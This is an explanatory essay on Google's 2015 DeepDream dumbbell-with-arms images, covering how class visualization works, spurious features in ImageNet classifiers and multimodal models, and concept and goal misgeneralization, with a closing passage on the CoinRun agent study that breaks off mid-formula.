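# DeepDream's dumbbells with arms

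## The 2015 pictures and how they were made

On 18 June 2015 two software engineers and an intern at Google published four computer-generated pictures of dumbbells. A program made them by adjusting pixels until a neural network that sorts photographs into categories responded strongly to the result as a dumbbell. The pictures showed recognizable dumbbells, along with muscular arms. They have become a stock example of a machine learning to treat what usually accompanies an object as part of the object. They are usually called DeepDream, a name the same three people gave to a related method two weeks later.

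### The post and its "maybe"

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) use the dumbbells to illustrate a problem with training by example. An engineer shows a network many pictures of forks and hopes it learns what matters (a handle, two to four tines) and ignores what doesn't (size, colour, orientation). They suggest checking this by making a picture of what the network has learned.

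The dumbbells are their only example of such a check revealing a fault. They write that the pictures do contain dumbbells, but that none seems complete without a weightlifter to lift it. They conclude that the network "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell" and suggest a cause: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it." Their only other comment on the dumbbells is that visualization can help correct training mishaps of this kind.

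The "maybe" applies only to the cause. The diagnosis just before it is unhedged, although the four pictures are the only evidence for either.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also leave out most of what a reader would need to check the guess. They describe the network only as "one neural net we designed" and do not say which photographs it was trained on. They do not say how many of the dumbbell photographs showed an arm, or report retraining the network with pictures of bare dumbbells to see whether the arms went away. They say more about other images in the post. They credit a set of dreamlike landscapes to a network trained at MIT on pictures of places, and they mention that the network behind some animal-filled clouds was trained mostly on pictures of animals.

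The most likely candidate for the network that made the dumbbell pictures is GoogLeNet, a Google classifier whose "Inception" architecture gave the post its title. GoogLeNet was trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs that includes a dumbbell category. Tyka later used it to make broadly similar pictures in *Class visualization with bilateral filters*. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and Google had many other networks.

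### What a classifier computes

A classifier here is a trained network that gives an image one score for each of its categories. The image goes in as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and passes through a stack of layers, 10 to 30 of them in the networks that Mordvintsev and colleagues describe. Units in the first layers respond to edges and corners, units in the middle layers to shapes and parts such as a door or a leaf, and units near the end to whole buildings or trees. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and switches on if the sum is large enough.

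Everything the network has learned is stored in those weights, and there can be ten million or more of them. Scientific American's *Teaching Machines to See* explains how they are set. The weights start out random. The network receives a photograph with a label, such as "husky", and guesses what it shows. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to bring the guess closer to the label, and repeats this for a million or more pictures. After that the weights stay fixed, and the network can classify new photographs.

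In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman at Oxford used a neural network typical of the period. They trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1000 categories, an average of about 1200 per category. On photographs held back for validation, its first choice was right about 60 percent of the time, and the right answer was among its top five choices about 82 percent of the time.

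In this kind of training, each label applies to a whole photograph, and nobody outlines the object. If a picture of someone lifting a weight is labeled "dumbbell", the label also covers the hand, the forearm and the gym wall, which is how an arm could come to count as evidence for the category.

The last layer of the network produces one number per category, the class score. A final formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

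$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for category $c$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the categories. The distinction between score and probability matters for making pictures.

### From a score to a picture

During training the photographs stay fixed and the weights change. Class visualization, the method behind the dumbbells, reverses this: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The procedure goes like this:

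1. Start with an image that shows nothing in particular, such as random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the score for "dumbbell".
3. Work backwards through the layers to find out, for each number in the image, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the dumbbell score, and by how much. The full list of these slopes is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels.
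4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score.
5. Nudge the image back towards the look of a photograph, for example by blurring it a little, and return to step 2.

Step 3 uses backpropagation, the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights. For a colour image 227 pixels on a side, a common size at the time, the gradient has 154,587 entries, one for each colour value in the image, and each round changes all of those values at once.

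Simonyan and colleagues put the goal in one line. They looked for the image $I$ that achieves

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the class score. The second is the sum of the squares of all the pixel values, and $\lambda$ is a number the experimenter picks to set how heavily large values count against the image. Before training they had subtracted the average training photograph from every image, so "zero" here means that average photograph, and the penalty pulls the picture towards it. They also started from zero, where Mordvintsev and colleagues describe starting from noise, and they added the average back in at the end. For a step of size $\eta$, the rule works out to

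$$I \leftarrow (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\, I + \eta\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}$$

In words: shrink every pixel value a little, then add a little of the gradient.

Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw score for a category, not the probability that the classifier finally reports, to keep the search on that category. The probability can also rise because the scores for other categories fall. For example, if a network with three categories gives an image scores of 5 for dumbbell, 2 for cup and 1 for husky, the softmax gives dumbbell a probability of about 94 percent. If the image is then changed so that the scores become 3, −2 and −3, the dumbbell probability rises to about 99 percent even though the dumbbell score has fallen, because the other two scores fell further. A program that maximizes the probability can therefore end up making the image less like a cup or a husky instead of more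 like a dumbbell. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the probability, and the pictures were poor.

The method finds a local peak, an image that no small change would improve. Different starting points can lead to different peaks, so the method can produce many pictures of one category. That may be why Google had four dumbbell images to show, though Mordvintsev and colleagues don't describe how they made or chose them.

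### What the natural-image prior contributes

Mordvintsev and colleagues remark that the search doesn't work very well without step 5. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015), dated four days after the Google post, explains why. Otherwise, the search tends to find "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns and copies of some motif with no overall structure. These raise the score very effectively but don't look like anything recognizable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had found the same problem in an earlier experiment, in which they evolved random images until a classifier labeled them as cheetahs with more than 99 percent confidence. Scientific American describes the results as resembling television static.

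So a high score doesn't guarantee a recognizable picture, and the experimenter has to add a constraint that keeps the image statistically similar to photographs. This is the natural-image prior. The penalty in the Oxford formula is a weak one. Yosinski and colleagues write the general version as

$$x \leftarrow r_\theta\!\left(x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

where $x$ is the image, $a_i$ is the activity of whichever unit they want to excite (a class score, for instance), and $r_\theta$ is any operation that makes the image slightly more regular. They tried four such operations. One shrinks all the values, as above. Another blurs the image, which removes fine-grained noise. The remaining two set pixels to zero, either because they are faint or because they contribute little to the activity. auduno (2016), in *Peeking inside Convnets*, used a blur that gets narrower as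 the search goes on, and Tyka used a filter that removes noise but keeps edges sharp.

For the dumbbells, the only clue to the prior is general: Mordvintsev and colleagues write that the image should have statistics similar to natural images, and they give correlated neighbouring pixels as the example. If that was all they imposed, the prior cannot have supplied the arms. A preference for smoothness contains no information about anatomy. The arms must have come out of the weights, and the weights got them from the training photographs. (This inference would fail for some later methods. By 2016, auduno notes, Nguyen had begun using a second network, itself trained to generate images, as the prior. A prior like that could have learned from its own photographs that dumbbells and arms go together.)

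The pictures don't show how much the arms contributed to the score. Yosinski and colleagues, explaining why they set some pixels to zero, note that even when part of an image already shows the main object, the gradient at the remaining pixels is generally not zero. Those pixels therefore drift into some pattern too, which raises the score slightly. An arm could be a large part of what the network responds to, or it could fill otherwise unused space for a marginal gain, and the picture would look much the same either way. Later researchers have raised wider doubts about taking such images at face value.

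A year and a half before the Google post, Simonyan and colleagues published class visualizations for twelve categories, including dumbbell, lemon, goose and limousine. Their only comment on the set is that each image captures several aspects of a category's appearance at once, and they don't mention an arm. But they were demonstrating a method and had no particular reason to look for faults in the categories, so the omission is weak evidence that the network hadn't learned an arm.

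### How the dumbbells got DeepDream's name

Right after the dumbbells, Mordvintsev and colleagues turn to a different procedure. The program runs an existing photograph partway through the network, then changes the photograph to strengthen whatever a chosen layer has already detected, rather than a category named by the experimenter. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the program makes it more birdlike. The layer responds more strongly on the next pass, and after enough passes a detailed bird appears in the sky. Low layers produce strokes and simple ornament, while high layers produce animals and buildings.

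In *DeepDream*, the historian of science Miller traces DeepDream proper to the early hours of 18 May 2015, when Mordvintsev, who worked on filtering spam and pornography from Google's search results, got up and started coding. His first test image showed a cat and a beagle. He fed in the part with the cat and got back a creature with extra eyes on its haunches and canine features all over. The canine features aren't surprising, since ImageNet has 118 breeds of dog and only a few cats. The name DeepDream came with the code release on 1 July, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*, invited users to supply an image, choose which layers to enhance and tag the results #deepdream. The name then spread to everything in the original post, including the dumbbells.

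Class visualization and DeepDream both hold the network's weights fixed and adjust the pixels by gradient ascent. Both are forms of what researchers call feature visualization, which builds images to excite a chosen part of a network. The code is similar enough that auduno, in *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe*, could adapt Google's release to draw all 1000 ImageNet categories. Both procedures can start from noise. Class visualization raises the score of one named category, while DeepDream amplifies whatever a layer responds to. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes DeepDream's output as what is "interesting to the network".

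The dumbbell pictures are better evidence about the dumbbell category than any DeepDream image would be. They were made without a starting photograph, by searching for an image with a higher dumbbell score, and the arms appeared during that search. A dog's face in a DeepDream cloud shows that some layer has dog detectors and that something in the cloud activated them. It isn't evidence that the network confuses clouds with dogs.

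### The "maybe" in the press

Journalists picked up the post quickly and mostly dropped its hedge. ZME Science kept some of it, writing that the arms appeared "probably" because most of the training images showed people lifting the weights. Popular Science's *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence’s Dreams Look Like* stated the cause as fact, saying that arms were often in pictures of dumbbells, "so the computer thought that sometimes dumbbells had arms". It also reported that the work had helped refine Google's image processing, where Mordvintsev and colleagues had written only that visualization can help. The Conversation presented the dumbbell "requiring an arm" as a result of the project, compared this to believing that cherries only occur on top of ice cream sundaes, and concluded that the network cannot tell contingency from necessity.

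Google guessed that the network had *never* been given a picture of a dumbbell without an arm. Press accounts were more confident but made a weaker claim, that the pictures "often" included an arm or that "most" did. The weaker claim is easier to believe, but nobody had published a count to support it either.

Accounts differ on what the network got wrong. According to BuzzFeed News' *Now You Can See What Google's Algorithms Are Thinking*, it had trouble telling arms and weights apart. If so, it should give a photograph of a bare arm a high dumbbell score. According to The Conversation, the network requires an arm, in which case it should give a photograph of a dumbbell alone on the floor a low score. If it has only learned that dumbbells sometimes come with arms, neither result need follow. Anyone with access to the network could have tested both photographs in about a minute, but Mordvintsev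 and colleagues report neither score.

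## Why a classifier might count the arm as evidence

When a program searches for the image with the highest dumbbell score, the result can include an arm even if the network was trained on plenty of bare dumbbells and can recognize them. Google guessed that its network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm, which would explain the pictures but isn't necessary to explain them.

### What makes a cue spurious

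In statistics, a correlation is spurious when the two things have no causal link. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, analysed 65 papers and found four reasons for calling a cue spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human wouldn't use it, or it does harm. The arm is spurious in some of these senses but not others. It is irrelevant to what a dumbbell is, but it is a fairly good guide in a photograph of a gym. People use it too, and would guess a dumbbell from a blurry picture of a bent elbow over a weight bench.

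Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, avoid most of this by asking what the classifier does with the cue. They write $C_k$ for the set of all images that contain an object of category $k$, and $S$ for the set of all images that contain some feature $s$. The feature is *correlated* with the category if it appears in some images with the object and in some without it, so that neither $C_k \cap S$ nor $S \setminus C_k$ is empty. Taken literally, this requires only one image of each kind, but they add that the feature and object must occur together frequently. Arms easily meet this condition for dumbbells.

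A correlated feature becomes *spurious* when the classifier learns it as a feature of the category. The 2015 pictures are some evidence that this happened with the arm.

A spurious feature is *harmful* when it can trigger the category without the object in the image. For the arm, that would mean a photograph of an arm holding nothing being classified as "dumbbell". Google's pictures can't show whether this happens, because they all contain dumbbells too. Neuhaus and colleagues add that when two categories share a cue, the classifier tends to associate it with the category where it appears more often. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but they are more common in the fireboat photographs, so classifiers mistake fountains for fireboats.

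None of these definitions covers the opposite failure, where the classifier misses a bare dumbbell because the arm isn't there. Neuhaus and colleagues mention a well-known example, in which classifiers fail to recognize a cow on a beach because there is no grass. Google's conjecture predicts this kind of failure, which needs a separate test.

### What training rewards

For each training photograph, the loss is $-\ln P_c$, where $P_c$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is zero when the network is fully confident in the right answer and grows quickly as that confidence falls. The training program adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, and the formula doesn't specify what a dumbbell is or where it ends. If using a forearm detector lowers the loss on dumbbell photographs by more than it raises the loss on others, training strengthens the detector's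 link to the dumbbell category, and the same applies to detectors for gym mats and mirrors.

Bell and Wang describe the problem as a gap between the function the developer has in mind, which labels every possible image correctly, and the one that training finds. Training only finds a function with a low error on a fixed set of photographs, and infinitely many functions fit such a set perfectly. In their example, a classifier has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels in deserts, so a rule based on the background does well on them but mislabels a cow in a desert.

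When two cues always appear together, the training data can't determine which one the model learns. A post on the forum LessWrong, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, describes a language model trained to tell code from prose, where all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted them by language. If every dumbbell in Google's training set had come with an arm, the network would have faced a similar ambiguity.

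### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a classifier has to separate dumbbell photographs from other photographs, with equal numbers of each, and can detect only two things, a dumbbell shape and an arm. The shape is detectable in 95 percent of dumbbell photographs (in the rest it is hidden or too small) and in 1 percent of the others. An arm appears in 80 percent of dumbbell photographs and 10 percent of the others. If the two cues are independent within each group, the log-odds in favour of "dumbbell" are a sum with one term per cue:

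$$\ln\frac{P(\text{dumbbell}\mid \text{cues})}{P(\text{other}\mid \text{cues})} = \ln\frac{P(\text{shape cue}\mid \text{dumbbell})}{P(\text{shape cue}\mid \text{other})} + \ln\frac{P(\text{arm cue}\mid \text{dumbbell})}{P(\text{arm cue}\mid \text{other})}$$

A visible shape adds $\ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.55$ to the total, and a missing one adds $\ln(0.05/0.99) = -2.99$. A visible arm adds $\ln(0.80/0.10) = 2.08$, and a missing one adds $\ln(0.20/0.90) = -1.50$. The classifier outputs "dumbbell" when the total is above zero. The right-hand column shows the same calculation with an arm in 99.9 percent of dumbbell photographs.

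| What the photograph shows | Log-odds, arm in 80% | Log-odds, arm in 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell and arm | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Bare dumbbell | 3.0 | −2.2 |
| Bare arm | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Neither | −4.5 | −9.8 |

In the 80 percent column, the photograph with both a dumbbell and an arm has the highest total, so a program that changes an image to raise the score will add an arm. The arm is a spurious cue, but it doesn't cause errors here. The classifier puts the probability of a dumbbell at about 95 percent for a dumbbell on the floor and about 29 percent for an empty arm, so it gets both right.

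Training would teach the classifier to use the arm as well as the shape, because doing so lowers the average loss from 0.128 to 0.091, a drop of 29 percent. Most of the gain comes from photographs where the dumbbell is hard to see and an arm raises the probability the classifier gives to the right answer. A classifier that used only the shape would still give the same answer in all four rows and have the same error rate of 3 percent, so the error rate alone wouldn't reveal that the arm was in use.

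Google's conjecture corresponds to the right-hand column. The credit for a visible arm rises only slightly, from 2.08 to 2.30, but the deduction for a missing one grows from 1.50 to 6.80, and the classifier now rejects a bare dumbbell. This improves its accuracy on the training photographs, because requiring both the shape and an arm gives an error rate of 2.6 percent, against 3 percent for the shape alone. The classifier starts rejecting bare dumbbells when arms appear in about 99 percent of dumbbell photographs. In a category of 1200 photographs, a dozen bare dumbbells would be just enough to prevent this. If arms appeared only "often" or in "most" of the photographs, as the press reported, the classifier would probably still accept a bare dumbbell.

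Whether a bare arm triggers the category depends much more on how rare arms are in the other photographs. In the 80 percent case, arms would have to appear in less than about 4 percent of those photographs, instead of 10 percent, for a bare arm to trigger it.

The exact values are only illustrative. The cues aren't independent, because hands cover handles, and a real network weighs thousands of features across many categories. But its last layer does compute each class score as a weighted sum, which is close to adding up evidence.

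### Tests on real photographs

ImageNet has many cues like this. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, searched for them in 232 of its 1000 categories. They used an adversarially trained network, which is trained on images with small distortions designed to fool it, because the neurons in such networks tend to respond to things people can name. For each category, they chose the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score. They showed crowd workers the five photographs that activated each neuron most, with heatmaps marking the region responsible. Five workers judged whether that region was the main object, a separate object or background. By majority vote, they judged 160 of the 1160 pairs of neuron and category to be spurious, meaning that the region was not the main object. At least one spurious pair appeared in 93 of the categories.

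Singla and Feizi tested whether ordinary classifiers depend on these regions by adding noise to them and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from adding noise to the object itself. For drakes, noise on any of the spurious features cut accuracy by more than 40 percent, while noise on any feature of the bird cut it by less than 5. Averaged over categories, the two losses did not differ significantly for four standard networks. This is good evidence that the networks use the surroundings. But as Neuhaus and colleagues point out, the object is still in every photograph, so the test doesn't show whether the surroundings are enough by themselves.

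Their own study sets out to settle that. They start by splitting the class score into parts. In the network they used, the score is a sum of contributions from 2048 neurons, and principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, regroups these into components:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the score of image $x$ for category $k$, and $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is what component $l$ adds to it. For each component they built an image by gradient ascent from plain grey, much as Google had done for whole categories, again with an adversarially trained network. A labeler looked at ten components per category and marked a component as spurious if the generated image, the five most responsive training photographs and their heatmaps all pointed to something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per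 category, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second labeler then removed the cases the two labelers disagreed on, which left 322 spurious features in 233 categories.

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object, a check Google's post doesn't report. They chose 100 categories, with one cue each, and collected 75 photographs per category from a public set of nine million. For each photograph, two people had to agree that the cue was present and the object absent, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the category anyway. The resulting test set is called Spurious ImageNet. Classifiers label bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeder photographs show bees, which have their own ImageNet category, but the classifiers still label them as hummingbirds.

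The hummingbird feeder is a useful comparison for the arm. Feeders are visible in only about 15 percent of the hummingbird training photographs, but they appear in no other category, so a feeder is a nearly certain sign of a hummingbird. As in the invented example, a cue that is often absent from a category's photographs can still cause errors if it is rare elsewhere. Arms presumably appear in ImageNet with many kinds of tools, instruments and sports equipment, so an arm alone should suggest a dumbbell less strongly than a feeder alone suggests a hummingbird.

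The test set includes only photographs that fooled at least two classifiers, so it can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. Neuhaus and colleagues ran a small check without that filter, using ten photographs for each of three categories. Their adversarially trained network classified six of the feeder photographs as hummingbirds, eight of the canal scenes as gondolas and seven of the US flag photographs as flagpoles.

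### How much the training data matter

Neuhaus and colleagues compare classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC). For the hummingbird category, AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random photograph of a hummingbird a higher hummingbird probability than a random photograph of a feeder alone. A classifier that ignored the feeder should score 1, and one that guessed at random would score 0.5. The table gives the range of the classifiers' average AUCs over all 100 categories. It leaves out the adversarially trained networks, which did worst (0.630 and 0.651).

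| Training data | Mean AUC across networks |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1000 categories only | 0.748 to 0.882 |
| The larger ImageNet-21k, then further training on the 1000 | 0.845 to 0.921 |
| ImageNet-21k only | 0.808 to 0.951 |
| JFT-300M, a very large Google image collection | 0.875 to 0.924 |
| LAION, captioned images from the web | 0.858 to 0.912 |

Training on more data generally helps. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet-21k has separate categories for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training on it penalizes a network that treats them as hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. Fine-tuning the network on the 1000 categories afterward removes some of the gain.

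A classifier can be bad despite a high AUC, because AUC only compares probabilities. One network had an AUC of 0.93 on quills but gave the label "quill" to more than 70 percent of the handwriting photographs that contained no quill.

Hockey pucks are an extreme case. The AUC is 0.69, and the classifier labelled every one of the puck-free photographs "puck". The puck is tiny in most training photographs and sometimes out of frame, while the players and the edge of the rink fill the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the object "has never been learned at all". That goes a little further than the test, which shows that the rink is enough to produce the label. Showing that the puck contributes nothing would require photographs of pucks away from the ice. Still, the conclusion fits *Hard ImageNet* (2022), in which Moayeri, Singla and Feizi identified 15 categories with very strong spurious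 cues, including the puck but not the dumbbell. The objects in those categories were smaller and further from the centre than in an easier comparison set, and classifiers relied more on the surroundings.

The dumbbell is, however, one of the 100 categories in Spurious ImageNet, which means that Neuhaus and colleagues found 75 photographs without a dumbbell that at least two of their four classifiers called "dumbbell". The earlier Salient ImageNet work had reported no spurious feature for the category, but it examined only five neurons per category, in a different network. *Spurious Features Everywhere* doesn't name the dumbbell's feature or give its AUC in the text; both appear only in pictures and charts in the appendix. The feature could be an arm, but it could equally be a weight rack or a gym floor. The dumbbell's inclusion is therefore evidence of some harmful cue, but not of arms in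 particular.

### Subtracting the cue

Once someone has identified a spurious component, there is a cheap remedy. SpuFix, which Neuhaus and colleagues introduced along with the test set, subtracts whatever that component adds to the class score:

$$\text{corrected score} = f_k(x) - \sum_{\text{spurious } l} \max\big(0,\ \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)\big)$$

The sum covers only the components that the labelers marked as spurious for category $k$. The method requires no retraining or new labels. On the adversarially trained network, it raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. In the small unfiltered check, false flagpoles fell from seven to none and false hummingbirds from six to three. For VOLO-D5, the best network trained on the 1000 categories alone, the AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.907 with no change in accuracy.

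SpuFix's formula removes only positive contributions, so it cancels anything an arm adds to the dumbbell score but keeps any deduction for a missing arm. A classifier that misses bare dumbbells because of that deduction will still miss them. SpuFix targets harmful features, which are a different fault from the one Google conjectured.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Newer systems called multimodal language models take an image and a question and answer in words, rather than choosing from a fixed list of categories. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested such models for both failures: missing an object that is present and reporting one that is absent. For each object, they had GPT-4 list up to 32 things that often appear with it, then filtered the list. An automatic detector ranked photographs by how clearly each of these cues was present. They asked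 the model in three wordings whether it saw the object, and compared its answers for the 50 photographs where the cue was clearest with those for the 50 where it was least clear. For each object and model, they report the cue with the largest gap between the two sets.

On the 100 categories of Spurious ImageNet, recognition dropped by 6.7 to 17.7 points, depending on the model, when the strongest cue was absent. When the object itself was absent, the models wrongly reported seeing it in 5.2 to 18.8 percent of answers if the cue was present, and in at most 1.9 percent if it wasn't. Warning the model about the cue helped little. On Hard ImageNet, naming the misleading cue in the question narrowed Llama 3.2's recognition gap from 10.4 points to 9.6.

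An updated version adds Qwen 3.5, a model from February 2026, with a recognition gap of 13.8 points. The older Qwen2-VL had a gap of 6.7, though Hosseini and colleagues caution against using their figures to rank models. They also tested a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series on Hard ImageNet and found a 12-point gap between hockey pucks with and without an ice rink. The problem therefore persists in models newer than the classifiers of 2015, but these figures don't cover the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which are larger or newer than those tested.

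For dumbbells, the strongest cues were these:

| Model | Cue that helped recognition most | Gap (points) | Gap in false sightings, with weight plates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | kettlebell | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | yoga block | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | fitness tracker | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | floor tiles | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | yoga block | 6.0 | 2.0 |

These effects are small. Each rate is based on 150 answers, so a gap of 2 points is three answers. Picking the largest of many gaps also inflates the result. When Hosseini and colleagues ranked photographs at random and kept the largest of 16 gaps, it averaged 5.0 to 9.4 points, about the size of most of the recognition gaps here. Some of the false sightings may be correct, since a photograph of weight plates filed under another category could easily include a dumbbell.

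Arms do not appear in the table. Hosseini and colleagues report only the cue with the largest effect for each category, so either arms were on GPT-4's list and had a smaller effect, or nobody tested them.

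## Whether the network had the wrong concept of a dumbbell

Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that their network had failed to capture the essence of a dumbbell. That is a claim about a concept, and it takes an argument to get there from four pictures:

1. The images with the highest dumbbell scores include an arm.
2. Whatever appears in the highest-scoring images belongs to the network's concept of a dumbbell, so the arm belongs to it.
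3. An arm is not part of a dumbbell, so the concept is wrong.

All four dumbbell images that Google published include arms. But the search that produced them stops at a local peak in the network's dumbbell score, and Google didn't publish the scores, so an image of a bare dumbbell might have scored higher. The images show only that some high-scoring images include arms.

The bigger trouble is the word "belongs", which could mean at least four things.

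| The arm is... | What that means | Test | Confirming result |
|---|---|---|---|
| required | A dumbbell without an arm doesn't get the label | Photographs of dumbbells alone | The classifier misses most of them |
| sufficient | An arm gets the label by itself | Photographs of arms without dumbbells | The classifier labels them "dumbbell" |
| evidence | An arm raises the score | The same photograph with the arm and with the arm edited out | The score drops when the arm goes |
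| merely typical | Arms are common in dumbbell photographs but don't affect the score | A count of arms in the training photographs, plus the same edit | Arms are common and the score stays put |

The editing test needs a control, because painting over any part of a photograph can change a classifier's score. The experimenter should also remove something else of the same size, such as a patch of gym wall, and check that the score falls by less.

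The pictures count against the "merely typical" reading and support the "evidence" reading, because a search that rewards only the score is unlikely to draw an arm that adds nothing to it. The arm's contribution could still be tiny, and the pictures don't show whether an arm is required or sufficient.

Yet calling the network's concept wrong seems to require one of those two. If an arm only adds evidence, the category can still cover the right objects, as it did in the invented example with arms in 80 percent of dumbbell photographs. The network would make mistakes mainly in close cases, such as a fist around something too blurred to make out.

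### Contingency and necessity

The Conversation argued that the network requires a dumbbell to have an arm and can't tell incidental features from necessary ones. It reasoned that neural networks work by correlation and probability, and most dumbbells are associated with arms. People, it argued, combine shape, colour and other inputs into a stable concept, which lets them recognize a cloud in a drawing or talk about unicorns without having seen one.

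The premise undercuts the conclusion, because a learner that tracks probabilities well should learn that arms are *usual* if most dumbbell photographs have them. It would come to require an arm only if it saw almost no exceptions (fewer than about one in a hundred, in the invented example of the two-cue classifier).

A narrower criticism is fair, which is that the classifier's output can't show that an arm is next to a dumbbell but isn't part of it. The classifier has a single score for "dumbbell", and training never rewards it for making that distinction. It may still accept bare dumbbells and reject bare arms without any general representation of which features an object must have.

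A person asked to draw a typical dumbbell in use might well draw an arm too, and nobody would conclude that the person thinks arms are parts of dumbbells. Asked just to draw a dumbbell, most people would presumably leave the arm out. Class visualization is less like either request than like a guessing game in which a stranger has to name the object from a rough sketch, and adding a hand and biceps helps the stranger guess. But the person drawing can then erase the arm and confirm that what remains is a dumbbell. The equivalent check for the classifier is the test with a bare dumbbell.

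A poster in *Computers on Acid*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, argued that the network *had* extracted the essence of a dumbbell, because its pictures captured the function, being lifted by muscular arms, as well as the form. That is a reasonable view of how people think about tools. But the network learned from labelled still photographs, which don't distinguish "made for lifting" from "often near arms". A dumbbell also keeps its function while it sits on a rack, so a network that had learned the function should still recognize it there.

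### Many categories that fit the same photographs

Concept misgeneralization means learning a category that fits the training examples but departs from the intended one on other cases. Write $c^*(x) = 1$ if photograph $x$ contains a dumbbell and $0$ if it doesn't, and let $c$ be the category that the network learned. For a training set $D$, the definition becomes:

$$c(x) = c^*(x) \text{ for nearly all } x \in D, \qquad c(x) \neq c^*(x) \text{ for some kinds of } x \text{ outside } D$$

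If every dumbbell in $D$ appears indoors with an arm, then "dumbbell", "dumbbell with an arm" and "dumbbell indoors" all fit the labels. Which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its architecture and training method to favor some patterns over others.

Ordinary testing may not expose the problem, because test photographs from the same source as the training set would also have arms in them. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalize differently.

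Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created this kind of ambiguity on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The program went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Nothing in training had settled whether colour or shape defined the target, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the trainers wanted.

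The network's concept of a dumbbell is wrong only compared with what the engineers had in mind, which they never fully conveyed in the data.

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. They represent an intention as a collection of specific requirements instead of a single training objective, and ask whether a system that meets the requirements used in training will also meet others. For a dumbbell classifier, one requirement could be to recognize a dumbbell on the floor, and another could be not to label an empty arm as a dumbbell. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture an intention.

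### An agent that runs past the coin

Goal misgeneralization is a related failure in agents, programs that take actions and learn from rewards. Langosco and colleagues define it as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term capability misgeneralization for cases where the agent instead becomes incompetent.

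Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only way to earn points is to touch a coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran the course skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

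A success rate can hide an agent's failure to learn the intended goal. In a rerun by *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels didn't seek out the coin, but still got it in 59.13 percent of levels with random placement. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

An agent that ignores the coin could be heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested these two explanations by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through to the other side every time, so "move right" fits better. The critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The same training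 run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, moving right in the agent's behavior and being near the wall in the critic's estimates. Nobody has published a comparable test of rival explanations for the dumbbells.

Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But a little variation isn't always enough. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese near the top right corner, it kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

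Langosco and colleagues see a parallel with image classifiers, since both can rely on a cue that works in training and fails elsewhere. But a classifier doesn't pursue anything. Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward in the new setting and also

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

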